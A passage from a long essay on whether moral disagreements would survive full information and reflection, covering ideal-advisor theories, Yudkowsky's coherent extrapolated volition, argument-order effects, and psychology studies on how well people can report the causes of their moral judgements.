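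An argument of this form must rule out other explanations for the disagreement. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* replies that philosophers disagree because they have different evidence. This is plausible if evidence includes the books and objections each philosopher knows, since nobody has read everything. Philosophers would then be further from ideal conditions than they appear, and might agree more if they shared all their evidence. But evidence might also include intuitions, such as the sense that a murderer deserves to suffer. One philosopher can learn that another has this intuition without coming to have it too. If they disagree because their intuitions differ, more knowledge may never bring them together.

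Philosophers may also disagree partly because the profession attracts and rewards people who defend unusual positions. But selection can also produce agreement. More than half of the teaching assistants in the first study of meat were vegetarians, which the researchers say reflects the high rate of vegetarianism among American doctoral students in philosophy. Arguments may have converted these students, or people who already cared about animals may have been more likely to study philosophy. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, starting before their first philosophy course.

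Parfit's suggestion that secular ethics is still young would also explain why philosophers haven't agreed yet, though people could keep giving that explanation for centuries. Some of the questions philosophers disagree about may have no definite answer, but that fits badly with how confident they are in their opposing views.

One possible reply is that philosophers still disagree because they haven't reflected in the right way. Defenders of this reply usually recommend reflective equilibrium, but the method is described so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether any given philosopher has used it competently. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* doubts that using it would bring philosophers to agree. The paper adds that even if ideal reasoners would reach agreement this way, realists also want to say that actual people can know moral truths, and a method that works only for ideal reasoners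 wouldn't make that possible.

Leiter also has to explain why philosophers disagree so much about questions unrelated to morality. Sampson's main example is conciliationism, the view that people should become less confident when their equals disagree with them. Many excellent philosophers still reject it after intense debate. David Christensen, who finds the view attractive, accepts that by its own standard he should not be confident that it is true. Adam Elga tried to avoid this problem by making an exception for conciliationism itself, but Sampson objects that such defences depend on claims that philosophers also dispute.

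If philosophers can argue for years about conciliationism without agreeing, their disagreements about ethics don't have to come from different values. Philosophical questions may be very hard, or philosophers may have poor methods for answering them. A sceptic could reply that there are no facts about conciliationism either, but would then have to defend a much broader scepticism than most critics of moral realism want.

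Philosophers sometimes agree about what to do even when they disagree about why. The researchers who taught the classes on meat list Singer, Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who support eating less factory-farmed meat. Singer is a utilitarian, Regan argued that animals have rights, and Korsgaard is a Kantian. Because they start from such different principles, their agreement suggests that the case against factory farming is strong. Their agreement may still be limited. If farmers raised animals in comfort and killed them without pain, a utilitarian might withdraw his objection, while a defender of animal rights would still object to the killing.

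## Whether extrapolating a person's values gives one answer

A student might become a utilitarian after reading Singer and then, a year later, Regan, but a defender of animal rights after reading them in the opposite order. If so, there is no single view about killing animals that the student would hold after reading both. People who ask whether Ann and Carl "really" agree usually want to know whether the two would agree under ideal conditions, and that question has a clear answer only if each of them would reach a single view under those conditions.

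### From an ideal observer to an ideal advisor

The philosopher Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) defined morality by the reactions of an ideal observer who is no particular person. On this view, calling an act wrong means saying that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an online summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly. It has no personal stake or distorting passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth excluded moral facts from its knowledge because otherwise he would have been explaining wrongness by appeal to someone who already knew what was wrong.

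So when Ben and Carl argue about executions, they make contradictory claims about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as able to account for such disagreement. But the theory requires all ideal observers to react alike. If two of them could react differently to an execution, it would be false that all would approve and also false that all would disapprove, so Ben and Carl would both be mistaken.

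Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), started instead from an actual person's desires. He asked which of them would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts and corrects any faulty logic. As an example of a desire that would not survive, Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes wanting to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. Brandt added only facts and logic, so what a person wants afterwards still depends on what she wanted before.

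A fully informed person also has different needs than an uninformed one. Someone going to the cinema has a reason to check when the film starts, but her fully informed self would already know and not want to check. The American philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Shemmer discusses this "advice model" in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011). Railton was defining a person's own good, not what is morally right, but one can ask the informed self for moral advice in the same way.

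David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that to value something is to want to want it. On this view, a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value them, however much he craves them. Lewis held in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Smith then also required coherence, and claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things.

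Firth's and Smith's theories therefore require everyone's answers to match. Brandt's and Railton's theories allow Ben and Carl to differ permanently, but they still require Carl's own extrapolation to give one answer.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a powerful AI should aim at what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

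Yudkowsky explained this with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this should see that Fred wants box B. Fred has also decided to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but inspecting his mind would show that he simply hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he did, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred's extrapolated self wants. Yudkowsky included the phrase about growing up together because people form their values by talking to each other, and nobody would want a forecast of what they would become alone in a padded cell.

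Three quantities measure how far to trust such a forecast. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much the person contradicts himself, for example by rejecting a banana if he is given one and complaining if he is not.

Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI would consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.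 If the outcome depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should consult a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone would agree, but LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge, presumably because an AI that found little agreement would have little to act on.

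Yudkowsky doubted these rules even before he published them. People might be stuck with a bad first design from the programmers if changing it required broad agreement, so he suggested letting a strong enough majority rewrite it completely. The AI's first task would be to work out which procedure people would want it to use. He acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards, though they might also all lead to much the same one.

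### The same arguments in a different order

Extrapolating one person's values could give more than one answer. In an invented case, Ivy accepts any new moral principle that is consistent with the ones she already holds and rejects the rest. She knows that surgeons could sometimes save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs.

Suppose she first hears a good argument for "never use a person merely as a means". It conflicts with nothing she believes, so she accepts it. Later she hears an equally good argument for "always minimise deaths". That principle would require the surgeons to kill the sixth patient, which she now thinks they must not do, so she rejects it. If she hears the arguments in the reverse order, she accepts "always minimise deaths" and rejects the other.

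The two people Ivy might become have heard both arguments, know the same facts and follow the same rule for changing their minds. Neither ever contradicts herself, yet one would forbid the operation and the other would require it. Their disagreement doesn't come from chance, unlike the drift in Forethought's model of reflection.

Suppose Ivy has an identical twin, Jill, who starts with exactly the same beliefs and values. If Ivy hears the argument about means first and Jill hears the one about deaths first, they will disagree permanently about the transplant, although both are fully informed. Yudkowsky hoped that humans would mostly agree because they share their mental machinery, but the twins share all of theirs and still disagree. Similar machinery makes similar conclusions likely only if the order of the arguments doesn't matter much.

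The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of conflicts. If Ivy will hear ten pairs of principles, and each principle conflicts only with its partner, she could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of principles. Identical twins who each hear all twenty arguments in a separate random order have less than a one in a thousand chance of finishing with the same set.

Real people are less rigid than Ivy and may drop an old principle when a new one seems better. But if someone always prefers the newest argument, their conclusions depend just as much on the order in which they hear the arguments. Waiting until she had heard both arguments would help Ivy only if she could choose between them in a way that the order did not affect, such as by keeping whichever principle fitted more of her judgements about particular cases. Ivy's example therefore shows how a split can happen, but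 we can't infer from it how often splits occur.

Chappell raised this possibility against Yudkowsky in 2008. Suppose Bob could be corrected in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion about abortion, which he would then hold whatever else he heard. Chappell argued that there would be no fact about which conclusion Bob's original morality implied. He suspected that the problem was very common, and that there might always be some sequence of information that would bring a person to radically different moral judgements.

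This objection is damaging because Yudkowsky's comparison of moral errors with a calculator's errors works only if the question has one answer. If Bob would reach different answers about abortion depending on what he heard first, he can't be wrong about it in that sense. He could still be wrong in holding a view that he would reject regardless of the order in which he heard the arguments.

### Whether one mind could hold all the experience

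One might try to remove the effect of order by giving a person everything at once. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes an ideal bird's-eye view of one's possible lives that would include how each looks to the person living it. For instance, Carl's ideal advisor might have to understand what it is like to lose a child to a murderer and what it is like to be a murderer awaiting execution.

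Connie Rosati doubts that any single mind could fully appreciate very different lives and still prefer one of them. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains the difficulty by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she eats, but someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

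Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that her objections don't apply if "full information" means only what a person is capable of knowing. But people differ in what they can take in. If Ben can imagine a prisoner's fear and Carl can't, they may still disagree about executions after each has taken in all he can.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel also argued that the full-information approach does not work. A post co-written by crazy88 sets out his objections. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Living one life may also keep her from judging another fairly. Sobel therefore considered an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next so that it doesn't affect how she experiences later ones, and regains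 all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering thousands of lives might drive her mad, and she may see them very differently from how she saw them at the time. She might also have experienced lives so good that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Sobel gave a more general reason for these troubles. He says the limitations that idealising removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, a woman's love for her children may depend partly on her not having lived as the parent of a thousand others.

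The post suggests replacing the single advisor with a parliament of simulated versions of the person, each of whom had developed differently. They would vote and trade with each other. No member would need to live every life or lose any memories, but none could compare all the lives either. Somebody would also have to choose the members and set the voting rules. If half the seats in Ivy's parliament went to selves who forbid the transplant and half to selves who require it, the outcome would depend on the tie-breaking rule or on what one side offered the other.

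The post defends Yudkowsky's proposal on the grounds that it only has to help an AI find out what is valuable well enough to act, not define what is valuable. That is a fair reply if extrapolating Ivy's values gives one answer that is hard to discover. If it doesn't give one answer, simulating her more accurately will only show the split more clearly.

### Why idealise at all

Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that people's desires create value should want to improve those desires before consulting them. Sobel (2009) reports Enoch's example of a watch in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries before reading it, because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be no such reason to charge them. Similarly, correcting Carl's mind before consulting it seems to assume that there is a truth about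 executions for it to detect. Realists can accept this assumption, but people who think that Carl's values determine what is valuable for him cannot.

Sobel, who had attacked full-information theories fifteen years earlier, answers that the purpose of the information is to let people see what they are choosing. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best may clean her palate between flavours so that she reacts to the ice cream rather than to her toothpaste. She can do this without believing that there is a best flavour independent of her taste.

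This is a good reason to correct Ann's figure on deterrence, but less clearly a reason to make people calm, coherent or closer to the people they wish to be. It also doesn't settle Ivy's case, because both of her final selves know exactly what the transplant would involve. Sobel can justify giving people information without showing that it leads them to one answer.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was sympathetic to defining value by people's idealised attitudes, set out the difficulties that remained. If a machine's goal of making paperclips were written in a known place in its program, engineers could make the machine more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. A human has no such place, only a tangle of habits, feelings and beliefs. On the view Carlsmith was examining, a person's values just are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can test the procedure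 by checking whether it preserved them.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards. Whether her ideal self should read it depends on which description is right, and she can't work that out from the facts or logic.

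Ivy might say that the right procedure is the one she would choose if she were ideal. But making her ideal also requires a procedure, and choosing that one raises the same problem. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on one by the best rule. It also isn't enough that a person would approve of a procedure after going through it. A process that turned Ivy into somebody who cared only about paperclips could easily pass this test, since she would then be glad of anything that made her value them. Each self in the transplant example would likewise be glad of the order in which it heard the arguments.

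More thought may not end the process. If ten copies of a person could reflect for a thousand years, a hundred copies could check their work for a million. A mind that knew all the relevant facts might be so unlike hers that she could not understand what it wanted. Yudkowsky's rules would give such a distant self more power to warn her than to direct her, but she could not use them to judge whether that self was wise or had merely become alien.

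### What agreement means if there are several answers

People could still have some extrapolated values despite these objections. One could count only what a person would accept on every permissible path, meaning every order of arguments and experiences that involves no lies, drugs or brainwashing. Both of Ivy's selves would forbid killing a bystander to amuse a crowd, because it uses him merely as a means and also adds a death. She would then have an extrapolated view about the bystander but not about the transplant.

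On this approach, two people really agree if every permissible version of each gives the same verdict, and really disagree if every version of one opposes every version of the other. Ivy and Jill do neither about the transplant, so some disputes would be neither factual nor radical. The number of such disputes depends on which paths count as permissible, such as whether a path may include the novel about egoism. If Chappell is right that a suitable schedule could lead people almost anywhere, there may be very little that all paths share. Carlsmith is more hopeful, and thinks that none of his remotely plausible selves would want to torture cats, even if they differed over much else.

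Another possibility is to choose the procedure by the person's present standards. Yudkowsky partly does this, since he wants people's wishes extrapolated in the way they wish. The approach also answers Rosati's worry that a person may not care what her ideal advisor wants. Someone who hates chocolate, for example, need not order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about what to be like are among her current motivations, so an extrapolation can take them into account.

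If people's values are extrapolated using their own standards for changing their minds, two people could share every moral principle today and still really disagree, because their standards differ. Ivy might think she should hear all the arguments before accepting any, while Jill might think it a virtue to stand by her first commitments. But many people have no settled standards of this kind, or have conflicting ones. Carlsmith also objects that this approach makes the standards immune to correction. If Ivy discovered that her favourite method would make her stop loving her friends, she might reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the method.

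A third reply is to accept that extrapolation gives a range of answers, and to treat agreement as a matter of degree. Suppose that 90% of Ivy's permissible selves and 90% of Jill's would forbid the transplant. If we pick one self of each at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). So two people's selves could sometimes disagree even if the two people had identical values.

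The percentages also depend on how the arguments are counted. In the original example, half of the possible orders lead Ivy to forbid the transplant. Suppose somebody adds an argument for "never kill an innocent person", which is consistent with the principle about means but not with minimising deaths. There are now six possible orders, and Ivy accepts "always minimise deaths" only in the two where she hears it first. The share of her selves who forbid the transplant rises from half to two-thirds, only because their side has two arguments instead of one.

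Carlsmith concludes that a person can consult her possible selves but has to choose which to follow. If he is right, nobody can discover in advance whether Ivy and Jill would agree about the transplant, because that depends partly on a choice they haven't made. If they went through the arguments together, as Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up together suggests, they would accept the same principle, whichever it was, but we could infer little from their agreement about people who heard the arguments in a different order.

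## How well people can report what produces their moral judgements

To work out what Ivy would think after hearing every argument, we first have to know what she thinks now and what makes her think it. We could ask her, but if Yudkowsky is right that people can't read their own morality, her answer may be wrong. Psychologists have been testing claims of this kind since the 1970s.

### Four things a person might know

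Suppose Ivy hears about a surgeon who killed one patient for his organs and used them to save five others. She judges that the surgeon acted wrongly. She might know four things about this judgement.

1. The verdict, which is that the surgeon acted wrongly.
2. The feeling behind it, such as horror.
3. The features of the case that caused it. Perhaps it mattered to her that the surgeon killed the patient instead of letting him die, that he did it with his own hands, or that he used the death as a means of saving the others.
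4. The rule that connects features to verdicts, including how much each feature counts and which one wins when they conflict.

Ivy can know the first two without knowing the others. She may say she condemns the surgeon for breaking his professional oath. But if she would condemn a plumber, who took no such oath, just as strongly for doing the same thing, she is wrong about what caused her verdict.

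When someone explains what produced her moral judgement of a story, her answer alone can't show whether she is right. To find out, a researcher has to change one feature of the story, keep everything else the same, and see whether her judgement changes. Most experiments on this subject compare the effect of such a change with what people say about it.

### Stockings, accents and job applicants

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied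 that it had mattered.

People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The first group said these traits had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made the traits irritating. Someone who says she condemns the detention of immigrants because they are vulnerable could sincerely make the same mistake.

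Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, not by looking inward. For example, the weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with women who read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files varied in five ways, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Another group, the observers, read no file and guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

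The women accurately reported what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. The women's reports were inaccurate for how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic she seemed (0.14) and how flexible she seemed (0.11), and the observers did no better. On all four ratings, the reports and guesses were very similar. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what makes people seem clever or likeable. They proposed that researchers should credit a person with awareness of a cause only if she reports it more accurately than an outsider could guess it.

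Each of these correlations comes from only five details. If those five are a sample of the details the researchers might have tested, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90, so the women may have known more about their own reactions than the correlations indicate.

People are also sometimes right to leave out a cause that affected the group. In another of the studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Hardly any students mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so they were right not to mention the pairs.

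Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that something else may often have influenced people more than the cause under study, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They accepted that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Their argument concerns only the third and fourth items on Ivy's list.

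Of the research reviewed in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on bystanders comes closest to morality. People are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Yet participants said the other witnesses had not influenced them, however the researchers phrased the question. They failed to report a cause of their behaviour, though embarrassment may partly explain their denials.

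Nisbett and Wilson's theory is also relevant to the order in which people hear arguments. They pointed out that people would correct for the effect of order on their judgements if they noticed it. When Ivy explains why she accepts "never use a person merely as a means", she will probably describe its merits and is unlikely to mention that she heard the argument for it first.

### Keeping a verdict after the reasons fail

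The best-known experiments on moral reasons use a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex while on holiday abroad. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody, and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong. As reasons, they mention inbreeding or emotional damage, then remember that the story rules these out. Many end up saying they can't explain it but know it is wrong.

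*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) gave this reaction its name and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". Many psychologists have taken the reaction as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings, and that people look for reasons only afterwards.

The result was influential, but McHugh (2018), in a doctoral thesis on the subject, notes that the direct evidence for it came from this one study, which had a final sample of 30 people and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh tried to produce the effect himself, first in interviews and then in computer tasks with students and online participants. He found that the effect was real and that he could produce it reliably.

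It is harder to establish whether the participants truly lack reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the participants did have reasons, mainly that they did not believe the siblings' act was harmless, but that researchers did not credit these reasons. Readers may doubt a story's statement that nobody came to harm, as some of Liu and Ditto's participants doubted the artificial dilemma they were given.

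*The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, where Royzman and his colleagues made this argument, describes what real dumbfounding would look like. Cassie refuses a can of tuna only because she worries that dolphins died to produce it. She trusts her friend Bernie completely and shares all his factual beliefs, including that this tuna is dolphin-safe. If she still refused it because it "just doesn't feel right", she would be dumbfounded. People who condemn the siblings meet this standard only if they fully believe the story.

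Someone who accepts that Julie and Mark, the siblings in Jonathan Haidt's incest story, came to no harm could still say that they took a bad risk. Almost anyone could explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette, even if both players survive. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also explains such judgements by people's reasons rather than by feeling alone.

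McHugh tested replies of this kind in two further studies. People did not reliably state the reasons that might be governing their judgement, and they applied their moral principles inconsistently across contexts. This makes it doubtful that harm explains the whole verdict. A man who condemns the siblings for risking emotional damage, but sees nothing wrong with two colleagues whose affair risks just as much, probably has some other objection to incest. But he might think that siblings have more to lose, in which case he is applying the same principle to different facts. McHugh also tested two existing explanations of dumbfounding in seven studies and found only weak evidence for them.

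Someone who is truly dumbfounded may still know which rule she is following. If she condemns Julie and Mark because she thinks siblings should never have sex, she can state that rule and the feature of the case that it applies to. But she can't say why the rule is right, which is what researchers are asking when they press her for reasons.

Anyone explaining a terminal value eventually runs out of reasons. Carl can say that murderers deserve to die, and perhaps that people should get what they deserve. If an interviewer keeps asking why, Carl will have nothing to add, and may sound as puzzled as the people who condemn the siblings. But he might hold the belief for a reason he has never noticed, so we can't tell from his silence whether a new argument would change his mind.

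### Which principles people can state

A better test first establishes which rule people are following, then asks whether they can state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) did this with 332 people online in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. Many of their stories involve a runaway railway wagon about to kill five people.

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the wagon's path, and the man's body slows it enough to save the five.
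- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge, with the same result.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the wagon onto a side track. The lever also happens to drop a man onto that track, where the wagon hits him.

Each of the other three differs from Evan in one respect. Frank touches his victim, Jeff lets the man fall instead of making him fall, and Dennis doesn't need the man's death to save the five. The researchers wrote 18 such pairs of stories and asked people to rate how permissible each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, people judged it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act, worse with physical contact than without, and worse as a means than as a side effect. The difference was statistically reliable in 17 of the 18 pairs.

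Participants then saw some of their pairs side by side and explained why they had rated one act as more permissible. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a difference between the stories that would account for the ratings. The table classifies the 526 usable explanations, some of which fell into more than one category.

| | Acting or failing to act | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
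|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave a sufficient explanation** | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| **Gave one that didn't fit their ratings** | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| **Said they were unsure how to explain** | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| **Denied any moral difference** | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| **Claimed a slip or added facts to the story** | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could name the first feature, but fewer than one in three could name the third, even with both stories in front of them. Some people probably invented explanations. Although the same stories appeared in different kinds of pairs, people were much more likely to say they had clicked the wrong button, or to add facts that were not in the story, when they had to explain a difference in contact or intention.

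Some of the people who failed may have had no rule to report. In one of the pairs about means and side effects, the ratings differed by only 0.28 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.77. If the differences followed a normal distribution, roughly 45% of participants would have rated the side-effect story at least a point more permissible, and 33% would have done the reverse. The researchers asked only the first group to explain their ratings, and many of them may have rated the stories differently because they used the scale inconsistently. People may therefore know their own principles somewhat better than the table suggests. But inconsistent ratings can't explain why intention was so much harder to name than contact, because the average differences in ratings were almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.47 points.

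Naming a feature also doesn't show that a person was aware of it when they made the judgement. Cushman and colleagues accept that participants may have worked out the difference between acting and failing to act only when they had to explain their ratings. They think this happened with physical contact. Several people identified contact and then rejected it, including one who had judged pushing a man worse than pulling a line and wrote that "that view is hard to justify now".

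This suggests one way a moral disagreement could end without new facts about the case. Suppose two people disagree about Frank only because one of them is more disturbed by physical contact. If that person finds out what is disturbing her and decides it shouldn't count, she will change her verdict. She will have learned a fact about herself, and full information would presumably include such facts.

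Philosophers had stated the rule about means and side effects long before these experiments, calling it the doctrine of double effect. They compared cases much like Evan's and Dennis's and asked what would explain their own verdicts. They lacked introspective access to the rule in the strict sense, because they inferred it from their verdicts, but anyone with enough patience can do the same. So people can work out by reflection a rule that most can't state after a few minutes. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) investigated this principle using a large set of online answers and again found that people's justifications did not match their judgements.

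The hidden part may be how people understand events, rather than a moral rule. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, affect this understanding even when no moral question is involved. They also found that this effect partly produces the pattern in moral judgements. For example, people might see Evan as more of a cause of the death than Jeff. The moral rule could then be as simple as "it is worse to cause a death", which anyone can state. But the rural Maya in Abarbanell and Hauser's study saw that difference in causation without seeing a moral difference.

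Those Maya participants shared the distinction between means and side effects, which few people in the online study could put into words. The Maya participants lacked the distinction between acting and failing to act, which most of the online participants could explain. Perhaps people find it easiest to state rules they were taught, and taught rules are more likely to vary between societies. Two distinctions are far too few to establish this, but if it is true, asking people for their principles will exaggerate how much they differ.

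### Defending the opposite view

The verdict should be the easiest of the four things to know. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their verdict. Their experiment built on earlier work in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to notice 87% of those swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

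In the moral version, 160 people walking through a park in Sweden filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard, rating their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the group rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page, exposing the same statements reworded to mean the opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should.

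The researchers asked each participant to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. People immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed controversies, usually saying they must have misread the question. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked.

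Participants failed to notice almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. The reversals they accepted changed their ratings by 4.4 points on average, roughly from 3 to 7. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others, although politically active people were better at noticing them on controversies than on principles.

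These results are hard to reconcile with dumbfounding. The people who condemn Julie and Mark keep their verdict even when they have no reasons left for it, while many of the people in the park gave reasons for the opposite of their original verdict. Hall and his colleagues point out that if moral judgements came from gut feelings, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. The results may differ because incest provokes a much stronger feeling than government surveillance does. If so, neither experiment shows how moral judgement works in general.

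Participants may also have trusted the form over their own memory. A man who has just rated a dozen statements and sees his own mark beside one of them has good reason to think he put it there, and he can then work out what somebody with that opinion would say. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study that gave voters false feedback about their answers, similarly suggests that people interpret their own responses and infer the reasons behind them. The experiment in the park shows that people can explain a moral opinion fluently and sincerely when the explanation can't be what led them to mark the form. It doesn't show that they would have answered a fresh copy of the question differently, since they may have been relying on the marks in front of them.

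The reasons Ben and Carl give each other are therefore weak evidence about whether their disagreement is factual. Ben may cite deterrence because it sounds like a good reason, even if it didn't produce his judgement. It is still a better test to vary the number of murders an execution is supposed to prevent and see whether their judgements change.

The experiment also suggests that some disagreements are shallower than they look on a questionnaire. A woman who marks 8 against surveillance and then argues for it a few minutes later can evidently see some merit in both positions. Hall and his colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be a sign of openness on complicated questions. They don't know how long a reversed opinion would have lasted, because they revealed the trick to everyone at the end.

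### When people do know what they are weighing

More recent research on ordinary choices suggests much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the true weights, as estimated from the choices.

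On average, a person's reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a third study, where people chose between real films, the average was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without those people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, earlier research typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

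Morris and his colleagues also applied the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed. They showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers had far more information than those in the study of job applicants, yet the participants knew their own weights better than the observers did. People apparently have some knowledge of their choices that they don't get by watching themselves choose.

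In Ivy's terms, participants knew the features well but knew much less about the rule, which is how they had combined the weights. Some people add up all the advantages of each home, while others take a shortcut, such as choosing the home that is better on the attribute they care about most. Participants' reports of their method were more accurate than chance, but fairly weakly related to what they did, with standardised coefficients between 0.22 and 0.27.

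These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. People may have good access to the considerations they deliberately weigh, such as the quality of a kitchen when renting a home, and poor access to influences they would reject as reasons, such as a stocking's place on the table when deciding which to buy. Morris and his colleagues add that researchers in most early studies of such choices assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes together. Only 40% of Morris's participants did, so those studies may have underestimated people's accuracy.

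People may find it harder to report what produces their moral judgements than what produces their choice of home. The nine attributes of the homes were printed on the screen, but no label tells people that Evan uses a death as a means and Dennis doesn't. People also have little reason to be ashamed of preferring large kitchens, while someone who gives less weight to the suffering of people of another race may hide it, or may never admit it even to himself. A moral version of the experiment could present 100 pairs of cases that differ in the number of deaths, the victims' nationality, physical contact and intention, and then ask people what they had weighed. The results of Cushman and his colleagues suggest that accuracy would vary a great deal from one feature to another.

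Even a perfectly accurate report would describe only a person's present values. Omar might report correctly that he counts one citizen as much as twenty foreigners. A researcher could then predict how he would judge a new aid project, but not whether he would keep that number after further reflection. An accurate report of what students thought before their class on eating meat would not have shown which of them would change their minds. Ivy might even know the rule by which she changes her mind and still be unable to predict what she will think about the transplant without knowing which argument she would hear first.

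## What a person's morality can be inferred from

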